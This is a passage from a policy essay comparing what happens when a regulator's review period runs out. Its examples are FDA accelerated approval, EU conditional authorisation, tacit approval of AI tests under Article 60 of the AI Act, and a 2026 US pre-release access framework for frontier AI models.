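Most of these cases therefore reached a verdict. The eight open ones show how long a provisional approval can last, since even the most recent dates from 2020. The figures do not include how long each confirmatory trial took, and conversion is only an indirect sign that a trial succeeded. The study counts only two withdrawals for safety reasons; companies also withdraw drugs when a trial fails to confirm the benefit or when sales are poor.

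The FDA acted on new safety information for 36 of the 52 drugs, usually by adding warnings, and the median time to the first action was 2.2 years. Nine of those 36 drugs later received accelerated approval for additional uses, so the agency again agreed to wait for evidence on drugs whose safety information it had already had to revise.

The FDA says companies must report every year on the status of each study they are required to do. Some of these studies cannot have a useful deadline because they depend on an emergency that nobody can schedule. For certain threats, such as a chemical attack, testing whether a drug works in people would be unethical or impractical, so the FDA may rely on animal evidence. The company can study the drug in patients only if an emergency occurs, and otherwise the study stays pending indefinitely.

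Congress tightened the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug. By the date of approval, it must also set conditions for the trial, which can include a target completion date. The company has to report progress every 180 days instead of once a year. The law also gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing approval if the company does not pursue the trial diligently or the trial fails. These changes bring accelerated approval closer to a formal undecided verdict by adding a schedule and a more credible threat of withdrawal. However, approval still does not end automatically when the trial is late, and the FDA has to start the withdrawal itself.

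The European Union's conditional marketing authorisation puts more of the burden on the company. Under rules adopted in 2006, the authorisation lasts one year and lapses if the company does nothing. To renew it, the company must apply and report its progress on the studies it owes. If it applies on time, the authorisation stays valid until the authorities decide, and they can renew it repeatedly, so the yearly expiry guards better against neglect than against a series of routine renewals.

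### When silence counts as consent

Under the European Union's AI Act, an authority can approve a test by not responding. Article 60 covers real-world tests of AI systems for certain high-risk uses, such as hiring, education and policing, before the systems go on the market. The provider sends a test plan to the national market surveillance authority. In the text adopted in 2024, which set 2 August 2026 as the start date, the plan counts as approved if the authority has not answered within 30 days. Where national law does not allow tacit approval, the provider must wait for authorisation.

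This resembles the combining rule that passes a release unless a check has failed. The permission is the same whether an official read the plan and found no fault or never opened it. The Act reduces the possible harm with other conditions. A test may last up to six months and can be extended once, by up to six more. Participants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The authority can also inspect a test or stop it after it has begun.

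Consent is a weaker safeguard in policing. If asking for consent would make the test impossible, the provider may go ahead without it, as long as the test has no negative effect on the people involved and the provider deletes their data afterwards. They may not know about the test, in which case they can't complain if the authority has overlooked a problem. An explicit answer from the authority therefore seems more important for such tests.

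Tacit approval also shifts the effects of a staff shortage from providers to participants. Suppose an authority can examine 10 plans a month and receives 12. If silence means approval, two plans a month go ahead unexamined, whereas if it means refusal or continued waiting, the backlog grows by two a month. The authority has a reason to examine the riskiest plans first under either rule, but under tacit approval a mistake in sorting them exposes participants to a risky plan that nobody examined, instead of delaying a provider.

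A drug trial may usually begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects, but selling a drug requires explicit approval. The difference makes sense if a trial exposes few people, under supervision, and can be stopped quickly. The case for tacit approval weakens as more people are exposed or the harm becomes harder to undo.

With little effort, authorities could also use separate labels in their records for "approved after review" and "approved because the time limit expired". If an incident occurred later, investigators could then tell whether the review had missed something or had never taken place.

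### US government access to AI models before release

In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. There is no published rule about what it means if the government does not respond in that period. Reddy (2026) explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the framework relies on a classified benchmark of a model's hacking abilities. Developers can ask the government whether an unreleased model is covered.

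The order says that it creates no mandatory licence. Just Security, a legal publication, adds that the order cites no statute authorising one, and argues that the courts would quickly stop any permit system imposed without that authority. Formally, a developer could therefore release its model after 30 days even if the government had not answered.

The government's actions that month made this option look less realistic. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that an export-control order shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 only to a limited group for two weeks. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the federal government had vetted that group. OpenAI said it did not want this as the long-term default but considered it the best way to work towards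 wider access.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concludes that the voluntary programme is in practice a mandatory pre-approval system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, largely agrees. Neither contradicts the legal argument in Just Security, because a court can rule only if somebody brings a case. De Mooy suggests that the companies probably complied because resisting would have been worse for them.

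The government reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. Two months later, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026, in Lawfare) still listed as unresolved which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A developer that doesn't know whether its model is covered cannot plan a release date with confidence.

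Like Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, the limited release of GPT-5.6 let some use continue while a danger remained uncertain. But Anthropic published its reasons and the condition under which it might remove the safeguards. The organisations excluded from GPT-5.6 had no published criteria to meet, and outsiders could not tell what evidence would end the restriction. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the wider pattern as case-by-case intervention without clear rules.

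There is good reason to keep the test secret, since a public test of hacking ability could help attackers or let developers train their models to get a particular score. De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable and that parts of it should stay classified. She points out that export controls on encryption combined secret assessment methods with a public threshold, the length of the encryption key, so companies could work out their obligations. The government could similarly publish what triggers a review of an AI model and how long the review may take, without revealing the test.

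Delay also has drawbacks. RANE warns that restrictions on release and export could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Thirty days should be enough for an automated benchmark, but not for a long laboratory trial like the one Anthropic supported on biological weapons. If the government still has serious doubts on the last day, it needs a rule for what the developer may do next.

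### Who has to act when time runs out

The arrangements differ most in whom they require to act when time runs out. That also determines which mistake is likely if nobody does.

| Arrangement | Who must act at the end | If nobody acts | Mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional pass in a laboratory | Usually the customer, with no set date | The item may stay in use | Treating a doubtful item as a clear pass |
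| FDA review date | The FDA | The drug stays off the market | Withholding a good drug, or approving one in a hurry to meet the date |
| US accelerated approval | The FDA | The drug stays on sale | Leaving an ineffective drug on the market |
| EU conditional authorisation | The company, every year | The authorisation lapses | Losing a useful drug, or renewing too routinely |
| Article 60, where silence approves | The authority | The test goes ahead | Testing on people under a plan nobody has read |
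| US access to AI models | Unclear | On paper the developer may release, but it may wait | Releasing an unexamined model, or holding back a safe one indefinitely |

The FDA's review deadlines show that a cautious default does not prevent all errors. A drug stays off the market until the agency decides, which should protect patients, yet the evidence of harm concerns approvals. The pressure to decide on time comes from how others judge the agency. In fiscal year 2024 the FDA met or exceeded all ten of its review goals, but those goals measure speed. An agency that also had to report how often it later corrected decisions made near a deadline would have more reason to defer the doubtful ones.

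Setting the default against whoever controls the missing evidence usually makes sense. A drug company runs the confirmatory trial, so it can avoid automatic expiry of its approval by finishing on time. A default against a provider, however, would be unfair if it had submitted a complete test plan that an official had not read. The authority causes that delay, but a default against it, such as tacit approval, puts the risk on participants.

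A staged default could divide that risk. If the government had not answered after 30 days, for example, a developer could release an AI model to a limited group with monitoring, while general release would still require an explicit decision by a later date. The developer would get some benefit despite the delay, without everyone being exposed at once. This would work only if the early users could not cause the harm that the review was meant to prevent. If a model might help someone attack computer systems, even a small group would have to be chosen carefully, under criteria that applicants could read beforehand.
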